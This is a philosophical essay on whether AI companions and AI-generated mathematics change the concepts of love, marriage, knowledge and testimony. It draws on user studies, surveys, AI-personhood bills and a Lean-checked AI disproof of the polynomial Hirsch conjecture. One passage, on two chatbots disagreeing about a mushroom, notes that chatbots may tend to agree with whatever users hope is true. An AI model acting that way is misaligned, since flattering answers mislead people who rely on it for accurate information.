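Most doubts about whether a machine can love are doubts about whether it has a mind. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank ask what mutual love would require besides a mind. They tentatively conclude that mutual love between a human and a robot is possible in principle but hard to achieve, and they give what they call a job description for a robot that could take part in it.

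*From Sex Robots to Love Robots* examines three ideas that people associate with love: that the partners are a good match, that each values the other for the particular person they are, and that they are steadfastly committed. The paper predates fluent chatbots, and readers can now compare its list with products that people use.

AI companions offer a good match more easily than anything else, since users can choose a companion's looks, manners and opinions. But a match between two people depends partly on luck, and each has tastes that the other might not have met. A companion that adapts to everybody has no such tastes, and a user learns nothing about herself from finding that it suits her perfectly.

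To love its user, the robot would also have to value her in particular. An AI companion can remember her exams and ask how they went, but it would have been just as devoted to anyone else who opened the account. Some people are similarly indiscriminate after a breakup, but they usually become more selective.

In the study by Pang and colleagues, a man imagined marrying a woman someday, and his AI companion answered that she would always be waiting for him. He was so moved that he asked how she could be unreal. A promise to wait is a weaker commitment when it comes from someone who cannot leave, and also when a third party can break it, as a company does by withdrawing a model.

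The common objection that a robot programmed to love would not really love is weaker than it looks, because nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that made them affectionate. A better objection is that a company may train a robot companion to be loving so that users keep paying, whereas parents who bring up a child to be loving usually want the child to have a good life. This doesn't make mutual love impossible, since feelings that began for bad reasons can be sincere, but it does make loving words from such a companion poor evidence of love.

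### Wang Xiaowei on tradition and ritual

Wang Xiaowei, a philosopher at Renmin University of China, bases his doubts on social custom rather than on what happens inside a machine. In *关于爱情叙事，AI是缺席的* ("AI is absent from the story of love"), Wang (2026) argues that love is a custom as well as a feeling. Couples follow rules, mostly without thinking about them, on who pays for the first date and when to declare their feelings, hold hands, and start talking about marriage and children. He thinks love is incomplete without these rituals, which AI had no part in creating. A companion with a body might eventually fulfil all of love's functions, but Wang suspects it would still lack a certain "honesty".

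He explains this with the example of a foreigner who marries into a Chinese family and studies its Spring Festival customs so thoroughly that he can correct his in-laws. They respect him but don't feel that he celebrates the festival better than they do, and the more he knows, the more of an outsider he seems. A Chinese child who takes no interest in the customs celebrates more honestly than the foreigner does, because generations of such people made the festival what it is. An AI companion that performs every gesture of courtship perfectly is in the same position as the foreigner.

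The analogy is appealing but may prove less than Wang wants. The foreigner does celebrate New Year, if a little stiffly, so a companion in his position would be an awkward lover rather than a fake one. The argument also gives no reason to doubt the human partner's love. Noguchi grew up with stories of courtship and marriage like anyone else, so if tradition makes love honest, her love is honest.

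Wang claims only that people will take longer to accept these relationships as love because AI is absent from the tradition. He concedes that if AI plays a part in people's emotional lives for long enough, it may help shape the tradition, and that the boundary of love could blur in the distant future. There are already some signs of this. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), the planner of Noguchi's wedding arranges at least one wedding a month between a person and a virtual character. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* describes research by Ray Djufril and two colleagues on people who role-play marriage and pregnancy with chatbots. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion that she was pregnant, and they acted out prenatal check-ups and shopping for baby clothes.

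The concession raises a difficulty for Wang's view. If a history of shared ritual were all that was missing, even a machine that felt nothing could acquire it in time. But people could hold weddings with dolls for a thousand years without any doll coming to love its owner. Wang makes a good case that ritual is part of love, but mutual love must also depend on what both partners feel.

### How people with AI partners talk

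The way users describe their relationships with AI might show whether LOVE is already changing. Pang and colleagues asked their 30 participants, "How would you describe your relationship with your AI?" Twelve called it virtual, four called it real, six said it was both, and eight said it had begun as virtual and was becoming real. Of the eleven who had been with an AI for more than ten months, only one called the relationship simply virtual. Long attachments may change how people talk, or people who never feel that the relationship is real may leave sooner. We can't distinguish between these explanations by interviewing only people who stayed.

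We also can't learn much about LOVE from the answers, because a virtual relationship might involve love, as one by letter can, and plenty of real relationships involve none. Users may also be pretending. Pang and colleagues describe a "magic circle" within which users choose to suspend disbelief. One participant said that you have to play along, because analysing the algorithm ruins the romance. Another explained a loss of memory by writing a car crash into the story. An actor who says "I love you" on stage uses the ordinary concept of love, and a user who is playing along may do the same.

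Chen and Hiniker asked each participant how to refer to the companion and then used the same term. This was considerate and probably made the interviews franker, but the romantic vocabulary was therefore partly built into the study. One question was "Have you ever had an argument or breakup with your AI companion?" Seven of the 16 participants had broken up with a companion, and five of those seven had gone back.

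Surveys cover more people but are very sensitive to wording. In May 2026 pollsters at Elon University surveyed 1,000 Americans who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. This group makes up 27 per cent of adult internet users and includes people who only wanted entertainment. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of respondents considered their AI a friend and another 15 per cent said it was more complicated than that. Only 9 per cent had used it for romantic chat in the previous six months. Thirty-six per cent agreed that AI cares about their well-being. One respondent wrote that AI didn't care about her but was good at making her feel that it did.

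The same month, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults how likely they were to consider AI as a potential romantic partner. Its *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports that 92 per cent said they were unlikely to, and most of those said not likely at all. Yet in an earlier survey, 28 per cent of Americans said they had already had an "intimate or romantic relationship" with an AI chatbot, according to The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’*. The two groups probably did not have the same thing in mind. In Comment's *Ancient Loves, Modern Problems* (2026), S. J. Murray recalls mentioning a similar figure at dinner and wondering what it meant. One guest said it must refer to emotional affairs, which could not really count as cheating, and another disagreed.

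A pollster who wanted to learn about the concept LOVE would have to ask what would make people stop using the word "love". Chen and Hiniker came close to doing this by accident. One participant barely spoke to her companion for a time because she could not tell whether he had been programmed to act as he did or "genuinely liked" her. That doubt makes sense only if a loving partner has to do more than behave lovingly, so she was using the familiar concept and worrying that her companion did not satisfy it. This is only one case, but we can learn more about LOVE from it than from the percentages.

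### Refuse, extend, split or replace

People could refuse to apply the concept of love to relationships with AI companions, extend it to them, split it into several concepts, or replace it with a different one.

The best reason to refuse to call these relationships love is that the concept LOVE helps people tell whose care they can count on. A woman in the study by Pang and colleagues complained to her AI companion that if she were injured, all he could do was answer in text. If everyone called their relationship love, she would need another word for what was missing. We can still take her feelings seriously by saying that she loves him while denying that they love each other.

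The case for extending LOVE to AI companions starts from grief. In February 2023 the companion app Replika suddenly removed its erotic role-play features, and users were so distressed that moderators of the users' online forum posted suicide hotlines. Friends know how to respond if they regard this as the loss of a love, but probably respond badly if they regard it as the loss of a feature. Researchers have begun to use the word this way too. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) presents a questionnaire for love of AI, based on a 1973 theory of human love styles. But saying that users love their companions may not extend the concept at all. People already say that someone can love a person who never loved him back, and that is enough to describe a grieving user's loss. Saying that the companion loves the user would extend the concept, but the user's grief doesn't support that extension.

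Splitting LOVE would follow the pattern of brain death. Bagley gives this some support in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*. He argues that each existing theory explains only some of what a theory of love should explain, and that there are several kinds of love, corresponding to several ways of valuing someone as a particular individual. If so, LOVE could be divided into these kinds, and Noguchi and a sceptical friend could then agree on which kind she has. But a separate concept for love of machines might become a polite way of saying that such love doesn't count.

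To replace LOVE, people would ask more specific questions, such as who cares for whom, who owes what to whom, and who would grieve. A defender of this change could say that LOVE conflates these questions and that this sometimes does harm, as when someone who does all the housework is told that lovers don't keep accounts. Sicilia (2026), in *Love, Fairness, and Sharing a Life*, argues that loving acts can aim at sharing a life, and that fairness is then a proper standard for judging them. She offers this as a better ideal of love, so one could accept it and keep the concept. Her argument is also about human couples, and it would be just as strong without chatbots. People may also value LOVE itself, as Queloz says they value some concepts, and not want to replace it with a list of questions.

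Refusal, combined with the old idea of unrequited love, seems to handle most of these cases. People can then say that a devoted user loves her companion, that a user who only gives orders does not, and that nobody has good evidence of love in return. If AI systems turn out to have feelings, people can revise that last judgement without a new concept. Splitting the concept of love would become more attractive if ordinary speakers started to find "she loves him, but he can't love her" unhelpful for describing these couples. So far, many users say something like it themselves.

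### Marriage and the contraceptive pill

MARRIAGE differs from LOVE because legislators and judges can change who counts as married. But technology can change the practice of marriage even when the law stays the same. Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues describe how, after the contraceptive pill arrived in the 1960s, sex became increasingly separate from reproduction and long periods of dating became practical. The proportion of women studying law and medicine rose dramatically soon after unmarried women could get the pill. People married later, including those who did not use the pill, though it was only one cause.

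This greatly changed the practice of marriage, but it didn't leave anyone unsure whether a couple was married. A woman who married at 28 instead of 20 was still clearly a wife. Childless marriages also became easier to choose, and they still counted as marriages, as those of elderly couples always had, because MARRIAGE had not depended on children in the way that DEATH had depended on a heartbeat.

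The pill may have changed what people thought marriage was for. When most marriages led to children whether or not the couple planned them, it was easy to think that raising children was the point of marriage. Once couples could choose whether to have children, raising them looked more like one of several reasons to marry. This probably made it harder to argue that same-sex couples could not marry because they could not conceive together, though it did not change anyone's legal status.

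### Same-sex marriage

The Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2001, and many other countries followed. On one reading, "marriage" had meant the union of a man and a woman, and legislators gave the old name to a new, broader concept. On the other reading, the concept stayed the same and legislators removed a mistaken restriction on who could marry.

Justices of the United States Supreme Court disagreed along these lines in 2015. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the union of a man and a woman was the core of marriage and that earlier reforms had left that core unchanged. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, pointed out that some of those reforms were deep. The old common law, for example, had absorbed a wife's legal identity into her husband's. Marriage survived the end of that rule.

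A Dutch registrar who told two men in 1990 that they could not marry was right about the law. He might have added that marriage by its nature excludes two men. That would have been true of the concept he was using if the later reform introduced a new one, but false if the reform removed a mistaken restriction. In the second case, his mistake would not have been quite like that of a sailor who thought whales were fish. The law decides who is married, so no two Dutch men had been married all along without anyone noticing. The restriction would have been mistaken because none of the purposes of marriage gave a good reason to exclude them.

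The mistaken-restriction reading fits what happened afterwards somewhat better. Couples who were already married kept the same status, and the rules on property, inheritance and divorce changed little. Some countries had first offered same-sex couples a civil partnership with nearly the same rights, but many couples still wanted marriage, which suggests that they were asking to join an existing institution. Someone could still think that the sex of the partners was part of the old concept, but they would have to explain why so little else in the concept changed.

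### Marrying an AI

The same questions now come up about AI. *People Are 'Marrying' Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them* (Parham, 2026) notes that some arguments against human-AI marriage mirror those against gay marriage. Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator in Missouri, asks what would stop people from marrying an animal or a tree if they could marry a machine, and adds, "What's the standard?"

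A reasonable reply to him is that spouses have to consent and take on duties to each other, such as sharing property and making medical decisions. Two women can do all of this, so the old restriction excluded people who met every other requirement. A tree cannot consent or take on duties. A chatbot can produce the words of consent, but nobody knows whether they express a choice, and it cannot own a house or answer to a court for neglecting its spouse. One can therefore accept that restricting marriage to opposite-sex couples was a mistake and still think that restricting it to human beings has a purpose.

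No jurisdiction allows anyone to marry an AI, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026). A company called OpenVows nevertheless sells a "certificate of commitment" for $15. American legislators have been trying to keep the law as it is. Parham counts 23 bills since 2022 on rights AI systems could hold. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI. Nicola's bill passed the Missouri Senate in 2026, but a House committee unanimously rejected it after business groups and others objected that it would stifle innovation. Nicola is preparing another version.

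*H. B. No. 469*, a bill pending in the Ohio General Assembly, would bar any AI system from being the spouse of a human or of another AI system, and any attempt to marry one would be void. The bill would also declare all AI systems nonsentient for every purpose of state law.

The Ohio bill would be pointless, like a ban on marrying triangles, if MARRIAGE so obviously excluded machines that no competent speaker could apply it to them. Alexander and Caviola explain that such bills are meant to stop judges, who can arguably make law in a common-law system, from recognising AI systems as persons. So the sponsors seem to fear that someone could extend the concept to machines, and they want to rule that out in advance.

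Alexander and Caviola oppose the broad bills, partly because legislators cannot settle by vote whether a machine is conscious. They suggest that anyone worried about marriages involving AI should propose a law about marriage alone, which would also deny recognition to such marriages from abroad. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in claiming that these laws permanently close the question of AI personhood, since legislators can repeal them, though they may be slow to do so. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, told Parham that it would be better to consider one right at a time and ask whom it would help and whom it might hurt. Under that approach, an AI system could gain the right to make contracts without coming any closer to the right to marry.

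### Could anyone revise LOVE in the same way?

Legislators can revise MARRIAGE because being married is a status that the law confers. They can change the conditions from a set date, and registrars, banks and hospitals will apply the new ones. The Japanese parliament could make Klaus the legal husband of Noguchi, whatever Klaus is, but it could not make him love her. It could ban such marriages without affecting whether she loves him.

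No one has comparable authority over LOVE. Dictionary editors record how people use the word, and philosophers can only recommend a change. People would have to adopt the change gradually in conversation, so the new concept would have no start date. The closest thing to a reform is what Wang expects, that couples and their families will slowly come to treat new relationships as they treat old ones.

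The law could still speed this up. If a country began to register marriages to AI systems, the ceremonies and anniversaries that Wang finds missing would accumulate faster, and people might eventually speak of love between these spouses without hesitation. Some of the human spouses would still wonder whether the AI system really cared about them, and they would need a concept to express that doubt.

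## Knowledge and testimony

KNOWLEDGE is easier to test than LOVE, because we can check whether a chatbot gave the right departure time for a train but have no good way to check whether it cares about its user. Philosophers also have a well-developed proposal about what the concept of knowledge is for, so we can ask whether the concept still serves that purpose when answers come from AI systems.

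### Knowledge and the good informant

On the standard analysis, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The last condition excludes lucky guesses. A man who picks the winning horse on a hunch does not know that it will win, however sure he feels.

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Bertrand Russell's earlier example of a stopped clock illustrates the problem. A woman looks at a station clock that shows ten past three, and it is ten past three. The clock has always been right before, so she has good reason to believe it. But it stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, yet she is right only by luck, and most philosophers say she does not know the time. They have proposed many further conditions to exclude such luck but have not agreed on any.

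Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), asked instead why people would want a concept of knowledge. He imagined a simple community whose members need true beliefs, such as where to find water, but cannot find out everything for themselves. Because they have to rely on one another, they need a way to pick out good informants. A good informant is someone within reach who is willing to answer, is likely enough to be right, and has some recognisable mark of being right, such as having just come back from the well. Craig proposed that KNOWLEDGE developed from this need to flag good informants.

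This explains why luck matters. Anyone who asked the woman at the station for the time would get the right answer only by accident, and people want informants who are more reliable than that. One objection is that a burglar knows who broke the window but will never tell. Craig answers that people also want informants for their friends and for later occasions, so the concept of knowledge gradually loses the conditions that matter only to one person asking at one moment. Willingness to speak is one of these conditions, and it is the only one the burglar lacks, so the burglar still counts as knowing.

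Craig also distinguished informants from mere sources of information, such as a tree whose rings show its age. An informant understands the question, and can often see why someone is asking and add something useful. For most of history, only people could answer questions in sentences, so nobody had to decide whether a good informant was valuable for the answers or for being a person who gave them. That question now arises because chatbots can also give such answers, and they probably aren't people.

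### Who knows that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false?

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, such as a square or a cube. Its diameter is the largest number of edges on the shortest route between any two corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5 per cent over Hirsch's limit. Mathematicians then concentrated on a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions limits the diameter of every polytope.

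On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof, by one of its internal models, that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the question. He learned of the proof in an email from another mathematician, Jesús De Loera, who is planning a seminar to study it. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, no human had worked through the proof by 30 November.

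A computer had checked the proof, which passed Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) explains that a formal proof is one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that people generally leave the checking to computers.

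Who knew in the last week of November that the conjecture was false? On the standard analysis, knowledge requires belief, and the model may have no beliefs. Lean is also a poor candidate, because its output when it checks a proof is like the reading on a fuel gauge, and we don't think a gauge knows how much petrol is in the tank.

A better candidate is Sophie Huiberts, an optimisation researcher. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, she writes that she has not looked at the proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. Her belief is true, and the certificate is a good reason for it. Mathematicians rely on one another in much the same way. Most of those who say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true have never read the proof, and it would be very odd to say that they don't know the theorem is true.

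The remaining worry is about luck. Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement is the theorem people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses an earlier OpenAI release of 722 papers, a little under half of which came with some Lean code. It recommends several tests to run before relying on such code, and notes that in many cases nobody had run them systematically. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the post about the 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers is meant to prove a conjecture in algebra by Christer Lech, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

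Suppose a mathematician sees that this paper comes with Lean code and concludes that Lech's conjecture is true. If it is, her belief is true and she has a respectable reason for it, but that reason has very little to do with the belief's truth. She is in the same position as the woman at the station. Someone who trusts code that does cover its paper's main theorem is better off, but perhaps not by much if she never looks at the code, because about one in eight of those 290 files lacked the main theorem. If one in eight of a town's clocks had stopped, philosophers would disagree about whether a visitor who glanced at a working one knew the time.

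Mathematicians can remove most of this luck by reading the formal statement, which usually takes far less work than reading the proof. They can explain what is wrong with trusting a certificate blindly by using the old distinction between knowing something and being right by luck, so they don't need a new concept.

### Knowing without understanding

Someone who has checked the formal statement may still have no idea why the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The proof is hard to picture. Huiberts reports that the smallest polytope it constructs has a number of dimensions written as a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros.

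People have long been able to know that something is true without understanding why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand, and some mathematicians complained that they had learned nothing from the proof. But Appel and Haken understood their proof's strategy, whereas for at least a few days there may have been nobody who understood the Hirsch proof at all.

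Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, thinks that relying on language models without understanding their outputs threatens knowledge. He distinguishes two kinds of justification. A belief has reliabilist justification if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, whether or not the believer can say why. It has reflective justification if the believer has access to good reasons for it. Hila argues that only reflective justification produces knowledge, while reliable processes merely pass it on. He concludes that because language models have only reliabilist justification, people who accept their outputs without understanding them gradually stop producing knowledge.

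The Hirsch proof challenges one part of this view. Hila wrote in 2024 that language models transmit information whose reflective basis people have already established. But no one had established this result before the model proved it, so the model could not have been transmitting it. One could reply that the result will become knowledge only when a mathematician understands the proof, but this would mean that Huiberts did not know in November that the conjecture was false, even though she correctly believed it was and had a good reason.

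Hila's conditions may be less strict than his slogan. He allows that people who lack the reasons for a claim can instead evaluate how reliable its source is, provided they do so consistently. Huiberts did something like this when she looked for a certificate. If that is enough, she knew the result but lacked understanding.

How much this matters depends on what people want from mathematics. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres and later led the project to formalise his proof, says he values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. A checked proof provides those whether or not anyone understands it. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that his profession's aim was to advance human understanding of mathematics. By that standard, the Hirsch proof had achieved very little by the end of November,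 and De Loera's seminar may achieve more.

### Whether a model is a good informant

For Craig, a good informant must be likely to be right and recognisable as such. AI systems have become much more likely to be right without becoming equally recognisable as such.

One way to measure how often a model guesses is to take the questions it fails to answer correctly and calculate the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know". A rate of 50 per cent does not mean that half the model's answers are wrong, because the figure leaves out the questions it answers correctly.

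Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The first guesses wrongly on 50 per cent of the remaining 40, and the second on 5 per cent. The first therefore gives 20 wrong answers, a quarter of all its answers, while the second gives two, about one in thirty. Both give the same number of correct answers, but only the second is much use to someone who cannot check them. A low rate of wrong answers is not enough by itself, since a model could score zero by never answering.

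It can also be hard to tell when a person is bluffing, but human bluffers hesitate, acquire reputations, and blush when caught. In *Talking and Thinking with AI*, Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik (2025) draw on Dan Sperber's work on epistemic vigilance, the largely automatic way in which people judge whether a speaker is competent and honest and whether a claim fits what they already believe. They argue that a web search, though flawed, leaves users to compare several sources, while a chatbot gives them one complete and fluent reply. They also cite behavioural studies in which people using conversational AI spent less time cross-checking sources than people using a search engine.

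None of this makes KNOWLEDGE inapt. Fluency is now weaker evidence of knowledge, much as warm conversation is now weaker evidence of love, but a user still needs the concept of knowledge to ask whether the model knows the answer or is guessing.

There is a better argument that the concept of knowledge has become inapt. Suppose everyone agrees that AI systems have no beliefs, and that knowledge requires belief. Then "the model doesn't know any mathematics" is true, and someone who used KNOWLEDGE to decide whom to ask about polytopes would pass over one of the best sources. The concept would mislead her even though she knew the facts and applied it correctly.

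KNOWLEDGE would mislead an inquirer only if she took it to flag every source worth relying on, and it has never done that. Sailors relied on barometers and called them accurate or broken, without crediting them with knowledge. People can talk about AI systems in the same way. As more of their answers come from such systems, KNOWLEDGE will flag a smaller share of the sources they should use, and RELIABLE will have to flag more of them. KNOWLEDGE would then be one of several concepts that serve the function Craig describes, flagging good sources of information. It would be less useful than it is now, but far from failing.

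Many people already say that a chatbot "knows" things, despite the dispute about belief. They may be speaking loosely, as when someone says that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, or their concept of knowledge may never have required belief in the philosophers' sense. Either way, they use the word to distinguish questions on which they can rely on the chatbot from those on which they can't, as Craig would expect.

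### Testimony without a testifier

The concept of testimony fits AI systems less well. Philosophers use the word for any case in which one person tells another something, including a stranger giving directions. When a friend tells you that the train leaves at nine, she gives you her word as well as evidence, and you can reproach her if she didn't bother to check.

In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) argues that a belief someone gets from a chatbot is neither testimony-based nor instrument-based. An instrument-based belief comes from relying on a read-out, as when a driver looks at a fuel gauge. Freiman considers three accounts of how instrument-based beliefs can be knowledge. Keith Lehrer requires the user to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to defend this against objections, but does not say how much she has to know about its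 inner workings. Ernest Sosa lets her rely on the instrument's track record. Alan Millar appeals to her ability to recognise what a reading indicates. A driver can tell from the gauge that the tank is half full because the petrol causes the gauge to read as it does.

Freiman's main objection is that all three accounts concentrate on the user's senses and the device's reliability. They suit instruments with pointers and lights, but barely address the content of what someone learns. A chatbot produces sentences, which can be racist, misleading or badly argued as well as false, so he wants a concept that lets people criticise the sentences themselves.

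Testimony does concern sentences, but Freiman finds that both epistemologists and sociologists have assumed that the testifier is human, partly because technologies have no moral character. He considers dropping this assumption but decides against it, and instead proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs. Beliefs in this category are understood to have a non-human source, so an analysis of them can include how the technology works. The category also covers what the sentence says.

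His case against testimony is stronger than his case against instruments. A talking thermometer that says "it is fifty degrees" produces a sentence, but its owner forms the same belief, for the same reasons, as she would from reading a dial. It seems to matter more that a chatbot can answer almost any question, whereas a driver who has learned to trust her fuel gauge uses it only to check her fuel. The chatbot's reliability on one subject is therefore poor evidence of its reliability on another.

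It is also hard to sort actual beliefs into three categories. Someone who reads on Huiberts's blog that the conjecture is false relies on her testimony. She relies on Lean, an instrument, which checked a proof from an AI model. For the size of the smallest polytope, Huiberts relies on a chatbot and says so, writing "The robot tells me". Readers can therefore give that number less weight than what she says on her own authority. So careful speakers already mark the difference Freiman describes, without a technical term for it.

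In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) agrees that TESTIMONY does not cover AI systems but disagrees about what to do. Under most definitions, testifying requires an intention to communicate something, and Bell presumes that current AI systems have no intentions. This also creates a difficulty for other concepts that philosophers define in terms of testimony. An epistemic authority, for example, is someone whose greater knowledge lets her inform others through testimony. Trust and deference also seem to be attitudes towards persons.

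The usual response, which Bell calls the Revisionary Stance, is to alter such concepts or invent new ones until AI systems fit. His examples are Freiman's work and Rico Hauswald's proposal to analyse epistemic authority so that AI systems can count as authorities. He objects that this does little to answer the questions that first made people interested. When two AI systems disagree, for instance, a user needs to know which one to believe, and the label "technology-based belief" doesn't help her choose.

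Bell recommends treating the system as if it were a human testifier when considering a particular question. Scientists use models in the same way. They might think of gas molecules as billiard balls to work out how they collide, without concluding that the molecules are coloured and numbered. Bell takes his account of such reasoning from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who studied how scientists use analogies that hold in some respects and fail in others.

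Suppose two chatbots disagree about whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If they were human experts, one sensible step would be to ask several more. But agreement among experts counts for less if they all learned from the same teacher, and many chatbots have learned from much the same text. Chatbots may also tend to agree with whatever the user seems to hope is true. The comparison with human experts is useful here because it helps us notice where chatbots might differ from them.

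Still, Bell himself uses a new concept, "pseudotestimony", because he needs some way to refer to what AI systems produce. This is close to the kind of third category he criticises, though he gives no theory of it. Freiman wants to provide a good description of how AI outputs differ from testimony, which would also make it easier to say which differences matter. The two approaches look more compatible than Bell suggests.

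Neither Freiman nor Bell thinks that TESTIMONY has stopped working for human speakers. What is missing is a concept for chatbots' answers, a gap like the one EXOPLANET filled, and both have good reason not to fill it by stretching the old concept. If people counted a chatbot's answer as testimony, they would need another way to say that nobody had given them their word. The publisher Wiley draws a similar line. According to Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use AI more?"), the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article in July 2026 that Claude had written in full. Wiley does not allow AI systems as authors, so the article lists Claude as a method and the philosopher Simon Goldstein as the author, who is responsible for it.

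### Stenseke and Tranvik

In an article in the Swedish philosophy magazine *Svensk filosofi*, Svensson asked whether philosophers might have a duty to use AI if their aim is truth, or whether using it would undermine what philosophy is. The article prompted an exchange in October 2026 between Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Andreas Tranvik, a doctoral student in literature at Lund University.

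In *Välkommen till singulariteten!* ("Welcome to the singularity!", 13 October), Stenseke (2026) argues that people have repeatedly said that AI could do one thing but never another, and been wrong. After OpenAI's mathematical results, he expects this to happen with philosophy too, in three stages. In a transition period, philosophers test whether AI is better at philosophy than they are. In an age of verification, they mostly read and check what it writes. Machines could check work in logic and decision theory by themselves, but ethics and political philosophy would depend more on human judgement, because people have to test theories against human practice. Finally, in an age of monks, AI philosophy goes beyond what humans can follow, and they spend their lives trying to understand as much of it as they can. He says this might be a return to philosophy as a search for understanding.

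Tranvik (2026) replied on 23 October in *Kunskap är mänskligt!* ("Knowledge is human!"). He calls this prophecy and offers a history of the present instead. In his account, people first played with language models, then handed over more and more of their thinking, and have now largely capitulated, accepting what the models produce without criticism. He holds that the models are by nature indifferent to truth. Following the historian Françoise Waquet, he argues that knowledge, unlike information, depends on individual people with bodies, voices and relationships. He says people lose something when they automate how they make sense of things, giving as an example the rapid increase in academic references to works that don't exist.

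Stenseke's closing reply, *Kunskapen kan förbli mänsklig, även i singulariteten* ("Knowledge can remain human, even in the singularity"), appeared on 27 October. He agrees that knowledge as we know it depends on people, but says this cannot be its only point, because knowledge should also explain the world and help people live in it. He argues that humans make mistakes too, and that developers can train models to check their claims or answer "I don't know". He adds that on an extreme version of Tranvik's view, it would not matter whether people thought the earth was flat, as long as people were the ones who thought it.

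That last objection is unfair, because Tranvik's claim that knowledge needs human bearers doesn't imply that whatever humans believe is knowledge. Stenseke has a better answer on the models' indifference to truth, since a model that has learned to say when it doesn't know is a more useful informant. Tranvik could still say that such a model has only acquired better habits and doesn't care whether it is right, but those habits are enough for someone who only wants a correct answer.

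The magazine introduced the closing reply by asking what AI does to our concept of knowledge, but Stenseke claims only that AI is transforming how people acquire, share and relate to knowledge. Tranvik comes closer to a claim about the concept when he says that knowledge is turning into mere information. Yet he can make that complaint only because his own concept of knowledge is still intact. A reference to a book that doesn't exist fails by long-standing standards of scholarship. The two actually disagree about whether people will still care about understanding when they can get correct answers without it.

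### Revising or dividing KNOWLEDGE

Some philosophers wanted to revise KNOWLEDGE before there were fluent chatbots. Davide Fassio and Robin McKenna, in *Revisionary Epistemology* (2015), separate the question of what knowledge is from the question of what it should be. If the answers differ, we could revise our account of knowledge to match what knowledge should be. Someone who accepts Craig's proposal could begin that revision by asking what a concept for flagging good informants should require now.

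One revision would drop the requirement of belief, so that an AI system could know things. The concept would then fit the sources people rely on again. But people also use KNOWLEDGE to hold one another responsible. "You knew the brakes were faulty" is an accusation, and it would be strange to accuse software that nobody thinks can be responsible for anything. The opposite revision would add a requirement of understanding, which would please Hila and protect something Tranvik values. It would also imply that hardly anyone knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, or how their own medicine works, and people would soon need another word for what they have instead.

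These revisions conflict because we use the concept KNOWLEDGE for several purposes. Jennifer Nado, whose general case for splitting such concepts came up in connection with death, applies it to knowledge in *Who Wants to Know?* (2019). She questions whether the everyday concept best suits every kind of inquiry, and suggests that a range of related concepts might serve different inquirers better. For AI, the natural division would be between having a reliable answer and understanding the reasons for it. Sosa had long before made a similar division between animal knowledge, which needs only a reliable ability to get things right, and reflective knowledge, which also needs some grasp of why one can trust that ability.

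The usual reply is that AI changes how people get knowledge but doesn't change what knowledge is. Telescopes, printed books and pocket calculators gave people new ways to find things out and raised questions about when to trust them. People answered those questions by learning how lenses distort and which printers were careless, without concluding that knowledge had become something else. Mathematicians are now doing the same with Lean by working out which tests a certificate has to pass before anyone relies on it.

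On the evidence so far, this reply is mostly right. Everyone in the Hirsch case can describe it with concepts they already had. Huiberts knew that the conjecture was false but not why, and a person who trusted the wrong certificate might be right by luck. English already has separate expressions for most of what Nado's division would separate, such as "knowing that", "knowing why" and "understanding". The case for a general split would be stronger if these expressions were no longer enough, for instance if people who agreed on exactly what Huiberts had read and checked still could not tell one another whether to build on the result.

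A narrower change may be useful sooner. A mathematician who wants to use the Hirsch result has to tell readers what evidence supports it, and "known" is too vague for that. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reported in October 2026 that 42 per cent of OpenAI's results had complete Lean certificates, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers, quotes the company's own warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Journals could make these distinctions official, with categories such as "machine-checked", "machine-checked with the statement confirmed" and "understood by a human referee". Like BRAIN DEATH, such categories would serve a few specific purposes in one profession, and everybody else could use KNOWLEDGE as before.

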